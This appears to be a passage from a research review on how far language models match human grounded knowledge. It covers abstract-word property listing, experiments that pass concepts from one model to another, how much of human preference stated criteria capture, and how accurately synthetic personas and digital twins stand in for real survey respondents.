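Newer models come close to people when they rate words, but not when they have to choose what to mention. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words. People often explain abstract words such as "justice" through things they have seen, done or felt.

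In the main experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns, and repeated this ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. The researchers then calculated the percentage of each noun's answers that fell into each category. For each category, they correlated each model's percentages with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

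The calculation tests whether a model's answers contain the right kind of property for each word. Suppose that 60 per cent of people's answers for "adventure" concern the senses or movement, compared with 10 per cent for "theory". A model with the two percentages reversed would have the same average, 35 per cent, but would not match people's answers for either word.

| Task | Best model | Estimated agreement between groups of people |
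|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating words on named scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The second experiment used different words and categories. For the ratings, the models scored 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 statements that differed only in their endings, such as "I relate this word to emotion". Larger models were better at rating but no better at listing. The models listed far more word associations than people did and far fewer emotions and internal states. Their lists were much more like each other's than like people's.

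Results on the tasks differ so much because a rating question names emotion, so the model only has to judge how strongly "justice" relates to it. When the model lists properties, it has to choose four of the hundreds of true things it could mention. It may list courts, laws, fairness and equality even if it has learned that injustice makes people angry. The limit of four makes the difference larger, because a list would leave emotion out if it came fifth, while a rating could still be 5 out of 7.

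The figure of 0.97 is also a demanding standard because it compares group averages, and a model that answers ten times may be more like one person answering ten times. A standard formula from psychology can roughly estimate the effect. If the averages of two groups of *n* people correlate at *R*, two individuals should correlate at about *R*/(*n* − (*n* − 1)*R*). With *R* at 0.97 and groups of 20, two individuals would correlate at about 0.62, and one person would correlate with a group's average at about 0.77. With groups of 100, one person would correlate with a group's average at about 0.49. The best model's 0.37 is lower than both 0.77 and 0.49, so the use of group averages can explain only part of the gap.

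Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, for patterns of activity that follow people's ratings. They found some for every scale, and a few followed the ratings more closely than the models' own answers did. When they strengthened these patterns in the 4B model, it listed more properties of the matching kind. So the model's lists leave out at least some knowledge that it has. The models may also lack some knowledge, since both rated sensory qualities much less accurately than other qualities, as did the models in the study of 4,442 words.

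Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use is much easier to recover than knowledge it lacks. The people who wrote photo captions seldom mentioned what was absent from a picture until they were told to, and a model may likewise need a question that names what it tends to omit. Someone who asks a model what it is like to nurse a dying parent may get an answer about duty, family and loss. They may learn more if they know to ask what the work does to a carer's back, or whether carers ever feel relief.

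Chlapanis and colleagues think that larger models and more text are unlikely to close the gap, because learning to predict words encourages reliance on word associations. Larger models did no better, which supports their view. It is less clear that a new kind of model is needed. Developers could fine-tune a model on lists that people have written and then test it on new words. If its lists became much more like people's, the gap would have come mainly from a habit of relying on word associations. All three companies have released newer models since the study.

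### Bodies, touch and conversation

Blind people's success does not show that a model could learn the same things from text. A blind person who infers that bears have fur has probably stroked a cat. Blind people know distance from walking and size from holding things, and they can ask a sighted friend to explain a word. A model can do none of this, but it learns from far more language. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that a model such as GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. Its knowledge of axolotls is therefore not evidence that a person could learn the same facts from ordinary conversation.

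The blind participants were also an unusual group. Kim and colleagues recruited theirs for the animal study at a National Federation of the Blind convention in Florida, and Hauptman and colleagues also recruited at the organisation's national convention. Participants in the animal study averaged 15.5 years of education. Blind people with less schooling or fewer social contacts may know less about how things look. Animals may also be an unusually hard subject. Kim and colleagues point out that people in industrial societies know rather little about them, and that blind and sighted people might agree more about things they use every day.

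Most of these tests used words for both questions and answers, so they could miss knowledge that people express in other ways. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences*, asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to convey concepts through silent gestures and to list their features. A gesture can show how someone would hold or move a thing, which a list may leave out. Brain scans don't rely on verbal answers. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues used them to compare 21 blind and 22 sighted adults, and found that the brain develops specialised responses to "visual" concepts, such as animals and flashes of light, even in people who have never seen.

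None of these methods tests what an experience is like. Matching every human rating would show only that a model had learned how strongly people connect words with their senses. The blind participants had never seen red, though they knew that stop signs are red and could explain why.

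## Experiments that measure how much of a judgment can be stated in words

People often struggle to explain judgments they make every day. An editor may know by the second page that a story will not work, and then give reasons that also apply to stories she has accepted. A model trained on editors' written advice would miss whatever such reasons leave out, no matter how much advice developers collected. Three studies from 2026 tried to measure how much of a judgment is lost when someone puts it into words.

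### Passing a concept from one model to another

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, turned Wittgenstein's question about the aroma of coffee into an experiment. The experiment resembles a game between two people who share no language. One points at objects and says a word for each, and the other tries to work out what the words mean. If both then give new objects the same names, the second person has understood the rule.

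In the experiment, one language model, the sender, receives a description of a concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and labels a set of texts yes or no. A second model, the receiver, sees 30 of the texts with their labels but not the description, and writes a rule to explain the labels. The sender then labels new texts twice, once using the original description and once using the receiver's rule. The researchers compare the two sets of labels rather than the wording of the description and the rule, because a receiver can write a rule that sounds right without being able to apply it.

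They measure the match as mutual information, the number of bits that one set of labels reveals about the other. If each rule applies to half of the texts and the two agree on a fraction *q* of them, the mutual information is

*I* = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Agreement on 50 per cent of texts, the rate expected by chance, gives 0 bits. Agreement on 90 per cent gives 0.53 bits, and perfect agreement gives 1 bit. A sender that answers yes to every text also transmits 0 bits, because its labels never vary.

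Across 449 concepts, Llama-3.3-70B transmitted an average of only 0.043 bits to another copy of itself. If the labels were evenly split, this would mean agreement on about 62 per cent of texts. The average is low partly because some concepts had lopsided labels, including 121 for which the model answered no to every new text.

To find out whether more capable models would do better, the researchers tested 1,270 concepts from eight fields, including humour, patents and peer review. They used 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Mistral and Phi families. For this comparison they scored how closely each model's labels matched the consensus of the others, and plotted the score *y* against the model's capability *z*, which they measured with 240 questions that software can check. They then fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the results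 for each concept. The curve is

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*z* − *z*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling that *y* approaches as models improve. The researchers compared *L* with the score that the three best models reached on simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| Result as models became more capable | Concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached the level of the simple rules | 321 | How a joke sets up its punchline |
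| Agreement was still rising | 884 | Whether an imaginary world follows its own rules |
| Agreement levelled off below that | 65 | A distinct comic persona |

The ceiling resembles the floor that the limit account predicts, except that it appears as models become more capable rather than as data increases. The 884 concepts were grouped together because a straight line fitted their results better than the curve did. A straight line has no ceiling, so nobody knows how many of these concepts would level off in stronger models.

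### Why agreement levelled off

The researchers describe the 65 concepts as tied to identity and awareness of social groups. Such concepts, which include a community's in-jokes, are more common among the 65 than elsewhere, but make up only 23 per cent of the 65. Forty-one of the 65 came from humour. The researchers suggest that the models lack collective tacit knowledge, which Collins thinks people acquire only by taking part in a group.

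For many of the humour concepts, one of the researchers' own tests supports the simpler sampling account, in which the models lacked suitable material. The models had labelled jokes from Reddit, most of them short and without a named author, and such posts cannot show a persona that a comedian has kept up for years. The researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5-14B on published humour pieces of 250 to 1,500 words. For concepts that had levelled off and could be measured on both kinds of text, the information transmitted rose by 0.066 bits, while for a comparison group it hardly changed. Llama-3.3-70B showed a similar but less certain difference. The increase was largest for concepts such as parody and satire, and there was none for the likelihood of a joke spreading online.

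Some of the remaining concepts may level off because the description does not say whose judgment counts. Whether a joke mocks a community or belongs to it can depend on who is listening, so two capable models could reasonably disagree. Specifying a point of view in the description would test this, but the researchers have not yet tried it.

The classification is also fragile. When the researchers calculated capability a second way, the number of concepts that levelled off fell from 65 to 12, and a third way raised it to 273. When they fitted the curves separately to two halves of the texts, only 15 of the 65 levelled off in both. When one model passed the concepts to another, those that had levelled off did about as well as the comparison group (0.076 and 0.078 bits respectively for Llama-3.3-70B).

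The researchers also tested one newer model, GPT-5.6. It scored below the threshold on all 65 concepts, but also on 64 of the 65 in the comparison group. On the simple rules it was more accurate than any of the 14 models but agreed less with their consensus. A better model can score lower on this measure because it is right where the others are wrong, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of newer models. The researchers report no results for GPT-6 or for any version of Claude.

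### What helped a concept get through

Smaller models needed more explanation to transmit about the same amount of information. Llama-3.3-70B transmitted about 0.05 bits when given only the name "verbal economy and clarity". An 8-billion-parameter Llama needed a definition as well, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama also needed an explanation of why the quality matters.

The researchers had expected examples to help with concepts that are hard to define, since people can often give examples of things they cannot put into words. They added four labelled texts to the descriptions of 449 concepts. The information transmitted rose by 0.005 bits for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.007 for Llama-3.3-70B, and fell slightly for three smaller models. More than 40 concepts improved noticeably with each of the two larger models, but only four improved with both, about as many as would be expected by chance. Giving Qwen2.5-14B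 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help either. The receiver transmitted less information when it passed on chosen examples instead of a written rule.

This result may not count against learning by example, because every label in these tests came from a model. If the sender has never learned what makes a comedian's voice recognisable, the texts it picks cannot demonstrate it. Llama-3.3-70B was asked to write two absurdist jokes and two ordinary ones, and it labelled all four absurdist. Examples labelled by people who know the comedian might have worked better.

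The researchers examined two aspects of training, and neither explained which concepts levelled off. The frequency of a concept's name in Dolma, a public collection of training text, had almost no correlation (0.03) with how early models learned to apply the concept. But counting names is a crude measure, because most texts that contain a common phrase like "active voice" probably don't teach anyone to recognise the active voice. The researchers also compared seven pretrained models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The further training raised agreement by 0.036 for concepts that had reached the threshold, 0.034 for those still rising, and only 0.008 for those that had levelled off, a gain that could be chance.

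### Concepts that people agree on

People often agree on the concepts that gave the models trouble. The researchers searched for published measurements of human agreement and found them for 37 of the 65 concepts. On 28 of the 37, or 76 per cent, people agreed moderately or well. Many of these measurements use a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

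When annotators judged whom a dark-humour meme was mocking, κ was 0.72. If chance agreement were 50 per cent, they would have agreed on 86 per cent of the memes. But three comedians who rated the originality of jokes reached only 0.19. People also agree poorly about many of the concepts that were easier for the models. Human studies existed for 679 concepts that had reached the threshold or were still rising, and agreement was low for 53 per cent of these. The researchers conclude that the limits they found are limits of this family of models, not of language in general.

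The comparison is rough because many of the published studies measured something only loosely related to the concept. The highest agreement also came mostly from trained coders using a written codebook, who agreed partly because someone had already put the concept into words and taught them to apply it. People without that training can disagree sharply. Viewers of the American satirist Stephen Colbert, for example, disagreed about what he meant depending on their own politics.

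### Predicting what people choose

The articulation experiment used no human labels. In a separate study of preferences, Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts. None of the judgments were made for research. Editors had put stories on a home page, programmers had accepted code, academics had cited papers, and Reddit users had voted for jokes. The researchers turned these records into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

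For each task they built one predictor from stated criteria. Some were checks that a program could run, such as whether new code passes its tests. Others were descriptions such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning", and a language model scored every text against them. The other predictor was Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the texts and what people had chosen, with the criterion scores as an additional input. The researchers measured each predictor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

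articulated share = (AUC of the criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

The criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792 at predicting which stories readers would vote for on a Reddit short-story forum. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives an articulated share of 0.165/0.292, or 57 per cent.

For code, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85 per cent overall, though less for some individual tasks. For humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61 and 85 per cent. Votes for jokes on Reddit were near the top of that range, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. The articulation study found most of its difficult concepts in humour. Both findings can be true, because a few criteria that models can apply, such as whether a joke misdirects the listener, may be enough to predict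 most votes.

A longer list of criteria would probably not have closed the gap. On the story forum, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers projected that it would never exceed 0.668. They estimated what they had missed from how often their search still turned up something new. If the last round of searching improved the AUC by *G*, and a fraction *μ* of the criteria it proposed were new, the criteria still undiscovered should add at most

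*G* × *μ*/(1 − *μ*)

For example, if the last round had added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals had been new, the limit would be 0.001. This assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. Every criterion came from existing guidance or a language model, and no expert wrote any for the study, so an experienced editor might have stated something the search missed.

The size of the gap also depends on which clues count as irrelevant. A trained model can use features unrelated to quality, such as hints about when somebody posted a story. As the researchers removed the effects of such features, the trained model's AUC on the story forum fell from 0.79 towards a projected 0.73. At 0.73, the articulated share would be 72 per cent instead of 57.

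### What the criteria missed

Two people read texts that the fine-tuned model had rated much higher than the model applying the criteria had, and described what the texts had in common. They mentioned clear writing, twists and novelty, so people can name these qualities in ordinary words. But judging whether a story is new requires knowing what other people have written. The model applying the criteria saw one text at a time, while the fine-tuned model had learned from many competing texts. At least some of the gap may therefore come from knowledge of other texts, which a developer could supply.

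The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Written criteria predicted the selections of expert judges best and the votes of large communities worst. For academic papers, they captured 64 per cent of what was predictable about prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. There was no gap for magazines' and editors' lists of the best stories.

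The researchers see this as consistent with collective tacit knowledge, because a large group's norms may change faster than anyone can write them down. A crowd might also contain several groups with clear but conflicting tastes, which no single list of criteria could fit. The researchers checked this by building separate predictors for subfields in eight tasks. The gap remained, but they could separate only the groups they could identify. A story with thousands of voters also differs from a patent with one examiner in many other ways, and the study does not test the collective explanation directly.

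The gap can still matter in practice. When the trained model and the criteria ranked different papers first in a group, the paper that academics later cited was 4.4 times as likely to be the model's top choice as the criteria's. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, the ratio was 1.4.

### Rules that experts did not state

Even when a skill can be described, the people who have it may describe it badly. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this with tutors who teach mathematics to young children. Earlier interviews with four expert tutors had produced a three-step framework for responding to a pupil's mistake: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy. The new study gave GPT-4o 320 conversations that each ended in a mistake, each with one reply from a novice and one from an expert, and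 asked it to write out how the experts think. GPT-4o produced eight steps, one of which was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort.

The researchers then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes. Most received some form of guidance first. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the average reply fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

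| Guidance | Points below the expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o wrote from the conversations | 0.46 |
| Framework from the interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Eight steps GPT-4o wrote from the conversations | −0.09 |

GPT-4o's guidance was much better when it had seen the conversations and could use any number of steps, so the records evidently helped. It is less clear whether GPT-4o found anything the experts could not say. Its advantage over the interview framework came almost entirely from caring, with a difference of 0.82 points, and usefulness did not differ reliably. About 60 per cent of the replies from people who had the eight steps began with a phrase such as "Good try". The experts' framework also mentions encouraging the pupil, but as one option in a long list. GPT-4o may simply have put the experts'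 own advice where a beginner would notice it.

GPT-4o also wrote its own replies with different kinds of guidance. With general tips from two university websites, its replies were about as good overall as with the eight steps, but less useful. To check GPT-4o's scores, eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings matched GPT-4o's better for caring (a correlation of 0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). The study did not measure whether pupils learned more. Results for model-written replies were similar with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the older Claude 3 Haiku's replies did not improve with the guidance it wrote. The study did not include any model released in 2026.

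### Learning from what people do

These experiments separate two ways a system can learn a judgment. It can learn from a description, such as a definition or a list of criteria, or from a record of what people did in particular cases. The preference study shows that these records can supply some of what descriptions leave out.

People learn from each other's behaviour too. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60 per cent of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Adding rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review one another's work did.

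To learn from people's behaviour, a model needs a record of what they were responding to. Suppose thousands of home carers recorded a patient's breathing through the night and marked when they decided to call a nurse. A model might learn warning signs in the sound that none of the carers could list. It would learn very little from a log of only the call times, because the sounds that prompted the calls would be missing. Editors and voters leave useful records without extra effort, since the text they judged is already stored next to their decision.

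### From judgments to lived experience

The preference study does not show that the gap it found measures the part of human experience that words cannot convey. The researchers reject even a weaker reading, writing that the gap is "not shown to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it". They inferred its nature only by ruling out other explanations one at a time, and did not separate bodily from collective knowledge.

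Lived experience is even further from what the study measured. It models a preference as the sum of what a program can check, what criteria can state, the gap, and a final term that combines noise with personal preference. Only the first three count as shared. If a woman votes for a story because its hospital scene is exactly how her father's last week felt, and other readers are unmoved, her reason falls into the final term with the noise. The study was designed to find what a field or a crowd has in common, so it leaves out most of what is particular to one person's life.

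Choices also reveal less about feelings than about judgments. Two daughters might call the nurse at the same moment, one terrified and the other relieved that the end was near. A model that predicted both calls perfectly would have learned when carers ask for help, but somebody would still have to ask the daughters what they felt.

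## Synthetic personas compared with the people they stand for

Asking carers what they felt takes time and money, and some would rather not talk. A language model can in seconds answer a questionnaire as a grieving daughter, as often as a researcher likes. A *synthetic persona* is an invented person, described or played by a language model, used in place of data from real people. A *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about one real person and told to answer as that person would.

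Researchers and companies use personas in place of human respondents in surveys, experiments and market research. Developers also use them to produce training data, because asking a model to write from the perspectives of many different characters should make its output more varied. In 2024, Chan, Wang and colleagues proposed using a billion personas for this purpose.

### How researchers make a persona

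The simplest way to create a synthetic persona is to give a model a few demographic facts in a prompt. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) told each model that it was, for example, a Buddhist from Bangladesh and should answer with that person's knowledge and abilities. The model had to fill in everything else from what it had learned about such people.

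Some researchers first have a model turn the demographic facts into a life story. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example based on the survey record of a 34-year-old Black woman in Oklahoma with a degree and a low income. The model wrote, in her voice, that she had gone to university because she believes education opens doors. The real woman may believe that, but her survey record doesn't include it.

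Other methods use more information from the person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours on them over four sessions. Topics included personality, reasoning and money, and the last session repeated some earlier questions to measure how consistently people answer. Researchers can also put the transcript of a long interview into the prompt. In an interview, people can bring up things that no questionnaire asked about.

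### Why 200,000 generated accounts can be worth only 200

Suppose a developer has accounts from 200 randomly chosen Telugu-speaking carers, and 40 per cent of them mention feeling relieved when their parent died. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 7 percentage points. The developer then uses software to generate 200,000 variations on these accounts. If 40 per cent of the variations mention relief, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.2 points.

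That margin is wrong because the variations still rest on 200 people. If the true share among all such carers is 45 per cent, the variations will keep giving about 40 per cent. If this procedure were repeated many times, an interval as narrow as 0.2 points either side would contain the true share only about 5 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95 per cent.

The general rule is the *data processing inequality*, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply to training data in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. Let *X* be the facts about the group, *D* the real accounts and *Z* the generated text. *I*(*X*; *D*) is the mutual information between the first two, or how much the accounts reveal about the group. If the software uses only the accounts and random numbers, then

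*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

The proof adds up the information in *D* and *Z* together in two ways:

*I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*)

The second term on the left is the information about carers that the generated text adds to the accounts. It is zero because random numbers carry no information about carers. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the generated text cannot contain more information about carers than the accounts do.

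Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove a similar result for statistical estimates in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*. They compare generating data to the bootstrap, a standard technique in which a statistician repeatedly draws new samples from the original one. It helps measure how uncertain an estimate is, but drawing more of these samples does not make the estimate more accurate.

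*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents the ability to enlarge a sample almost for free as a key advantage of language models. In its example, replacing 100 human responses with 1,000 model responses raises the probability of detecting a small effect from about 52 per cent to over 99.9 per cent. The higher probability applies to an effect in people only if the model's responses show the same effect.

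Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which 40 per cent of people would answer yes to a question but the model answers yes 60 per cent of the time. With only a few simulated answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true figure, but from about 18 answers onwards it is too narrow. They therefore test a model on similar questions that people have already answered, and choose a number of simulated answers that keeps the margin wide enough on most of them. That number indicates how many human respondents the model is worth.

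### What a model brings from elsewhere

The worked example assumed software with no information beyond the 200 accounts, but a language model has also learned from text by many other people. Its training data may include English accounts in which relief is common after a long illness and rare after a short one. The inequality still applies, but *D* must now include everything in the model and the prompt. Generated text can hold no more information about Telugu-speaking carers than the model and prompt together, which may be more than the 200 accounts contain. How much more depends on how well patterns from other groups generalize to these carers.

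Personas can also rebalance what a model knows. If it has learned a lot about home nursing but rarely writes about it unless asked, a developer can use thousands of carer personas to generate training text in which the subject is common. Dale and colleagues regard synthetic data as a way to build prior knowledge into a system. For example, training an image model on rotated photographs teaches it that an object's identity does not depend on which way up it is. The developer knows this is true, but with personas the prior knowledge is the model's idea of a group, which may be a stereotype.

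In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) measured how much such knowledge adds to a real survey. They took 83 questions from two large US surveys and had models predict the answers from traits such as age, education and occupation. They also made predictions for over three million people in a census survey that did not ask these questions. Their estimate is

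average prediction in the census survey + average of (real answer − prediction) in the smaller survey

The second part corrects the model's bias if both surveys represent the same population. If the predictions explain a share *R*² of the variation in people's answers, *n* respondents give about as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − *R*²) respondents would without the predictions.

The best language-model predictions increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.6 per cent for health questions and 2.8 per cent for opinions. In a survey of 200 carers, that would be equivalent to adding five or six people. Conventional programs that had learned from other people's answers to the same questions increased it by 6.5 to 12.2 per cent. Language models are most useful for questions that nobody has asked before. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a conventional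 program trained on data from 1,000 people. The other models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, and all of them are older than the best current models.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that a researcher can use the same approach to divide a budget between human and simulated participants. But the correction always requires some answers from real people, and there may be hardly any for the groups most often missing from the records.

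### Nineteen studies of digital twins

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of digital twins with the people they imitate. The team, mostly at Columbia University, ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The topics included privacy, news and job applications, and several studies were new, so the model could not have memorised their results. To make each twin, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 one participant's answers to Toubia and colleagues' 500 questions. They then compared the twin's new answers with that participant's own.

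Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's answer, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's length. The twins scored 0.75, and random answers scored 0.63. People who repeated earlier tasks scored 0.82 against their own earlier answers.

On this measure, a model can score well without any information about the individual. If people's answers are evenly spread over a scale from 1 to 5, guessing at random scores 0.60 and always answering 3 scores 0.70. In the Columbia study, personas that used only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as twins that used all 500 answers.

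The extra answers did help to distinguish one person from another. For each outcome, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. On a question about lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.11 for twins given demographic facts to 0.56 for twins given all the answers, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Across the 164 outcomes, the average correlation for full twins was about 0.2.

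That correlation is low, but to match it, a conventional program needed about 180 people's answers to the question it was predicting. Even with 650, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The other influences on people's answers were either missing from the 500 questions or hard for both methods to extract, and some of the remaining variation was probably chance.

The twins also estimated averages poorly. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking 10 randomly chosen people would be about as accurate. In 94 per cent of outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's, so a company that tested a product on twins could miss customers with unusual needs.

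The twins were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The researchers suggest that the model's training data may represent such people better, but they did not test this. The twins' answers also tended to show more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts' answers did.

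GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results of the models the team tried, which included GPT-5. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) has since tested newer models on 17 of the original tasks from the Columbia dataset. Accuracy was 68 to 72 per cent, and most correlations were below 0.30. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 psychological effects found in the human participants, while Gemma 4 31B reproduced 5.

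The twins often failed because their answers were too well informed or too sensible. When people see a misleading number before estimating how many countries are in Africa, their estimates tend to move towards it, but Gemma's twins gave the correct answer, 54, more than 99 per cent of the time. When asked whether they would accept a vaccine that carried its own risk, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse, but in five of the models no more than 9.4 per cent of twins did. A twin can therefore misrepresent someone because the model has more information than the person does, and more data about the world would not fix that.

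### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested whether people's own accounts of their lives make better simulations. They recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI voice interviewer talked with each for about two hours. It asked for the story of their lives and their views on society, and based its follow-up questions on their answers. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, took a personality test, and played games with real money. They repeated the questionnaire, test and games two weeks later.

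The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the model's answers to the General Social Survey exactly matched each participant's. When the prompt included survey answers, the researchers left out the questions they were testing.

| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
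| A paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The figures are not comparable with the Columbia team's 0.75, which gives credit for near misses. Personas built from demographic facts did hardly better than giving everyone the same answer. Using the interview closed almost half the gap between demographic personas and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers brought that to about two-thirds.

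An early version of this study became known for reporting that its agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. That kind of ratio can make a model look better than it is. On the current figures, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent by the same calculation.

The interviews helped more because of what people said than how they said it. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point, to 68.7 per cent, and deleting 80 per cent of each transcript reduced it only to 67.1 per cent. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and enough information to infer answers to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.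 The sampling account would predict this, since the interviews supplied facts that the demographic records lacked.

In the economic games, personas based on interviews and surveys predicted people's choices no better than demographic ones, and neither beat the guess that everyone would make the average choice. People may describe themselves in ways that reveal little about how they act when money is at stake, or the model may have failed to infer their behavior from what they said. Participants' own choices were much more consistent than the model's predictions, so chance cannot explain all of the prediction error.

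Richer information also reduced most of the distortions the researchers measured. The spread of simulated answers was 70 per cent of the human spread for personas built from demographic facts and 87 per cent for those built from interviews and surveys. Demographic personas exaggerated the effects in five psychology experiments by a median factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for the richer ones. In one experiment, the treatment barely changed people's answers (0.04 standard deviations) but changed those of demographic personas by 0.23.

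Unlike the Columbia twins, these simulations did not favour better-educated or richer participants by much. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographic facts to 2.7 with interviews and surveys. For income, it fell from 3.7 to 2.6. Both were smaller than the gaps in how consistently the participants themselves answered. The gap grew only for religious attendance, from 2.7 points to 3.9. The two teams used different models, questions and measures, so the contrast does not prove that interviews made the difference.

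The studies also differ on political lean. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a project page from Columbia, reports that richer persona descriptions can make simulated answers more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in either their demographic or their richest simulations.

They also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers. It matched 75.2 per cent of answers, but 62.2 per cent when it had only demographic facts. Training did not make up for the missing information about the individual. All the interviews were in English with people in the United States, so the study does not show how well the method would work for a Telugu speaker.

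### Groups with thin records

Prama and colleagues tested personas in Bangladesh, where less text is available to developers. A sociologist wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender there, covering topics such as the July 2024 revolution and personal laws, including those on women's inheritance. Seven models answered the questions as eight personas, and people from the same groups answered them too. Three Bangladeshi judges then decided whether each answer fully addressed the question.

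People's answers passed about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61.7 per cent for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3 per cent for AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, the worst. Jamba passed only 27 per cent of the time when playing a Buddhist and 25 per cent when playing a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, while no group of people scored below 75 per cent. Models also did worse when playing women than when playing men. The experiment included no models released in 2026.

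The judges assessed whether an answer was complete, not whether a real Buddhist in Bangladesh would have given it. The prompts also contained only a demographic label, a method that in the US study did little better than always giving the most common answer. Personas based on interviews with Bangladeshis might have been much better, but this study didn't test any.

The models' answers were also too cheerful. They used words such as "harmony" and "freedom" more often than people did, and "corruption" and "violence" less often. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, found a similar pattern for disability. They asked Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to write social media posts as people with various disabilities, and compared the results with Reddit posts in which disabled people introduced themselves. The real posts often described serious difficulties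 and sometimes suggested depression. The models mostly wrote uplifting posts, and wrote about careers and entertainment more often when the prompt did not mention a disability.

Missing data may not be the main cause, because the Reddit posts were public and may well have been in the models' training data. Bombieri and colleagues suggest that attempts to remove prejudice from models have led them to overcorrect. If so, changing the fine-tuning would help more than collecting additional posts. The real posts may also be gloomier than most disabled people's lives, which would bias the comparison, because people may be more likely to introduce themselves to strangers online when they need help. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

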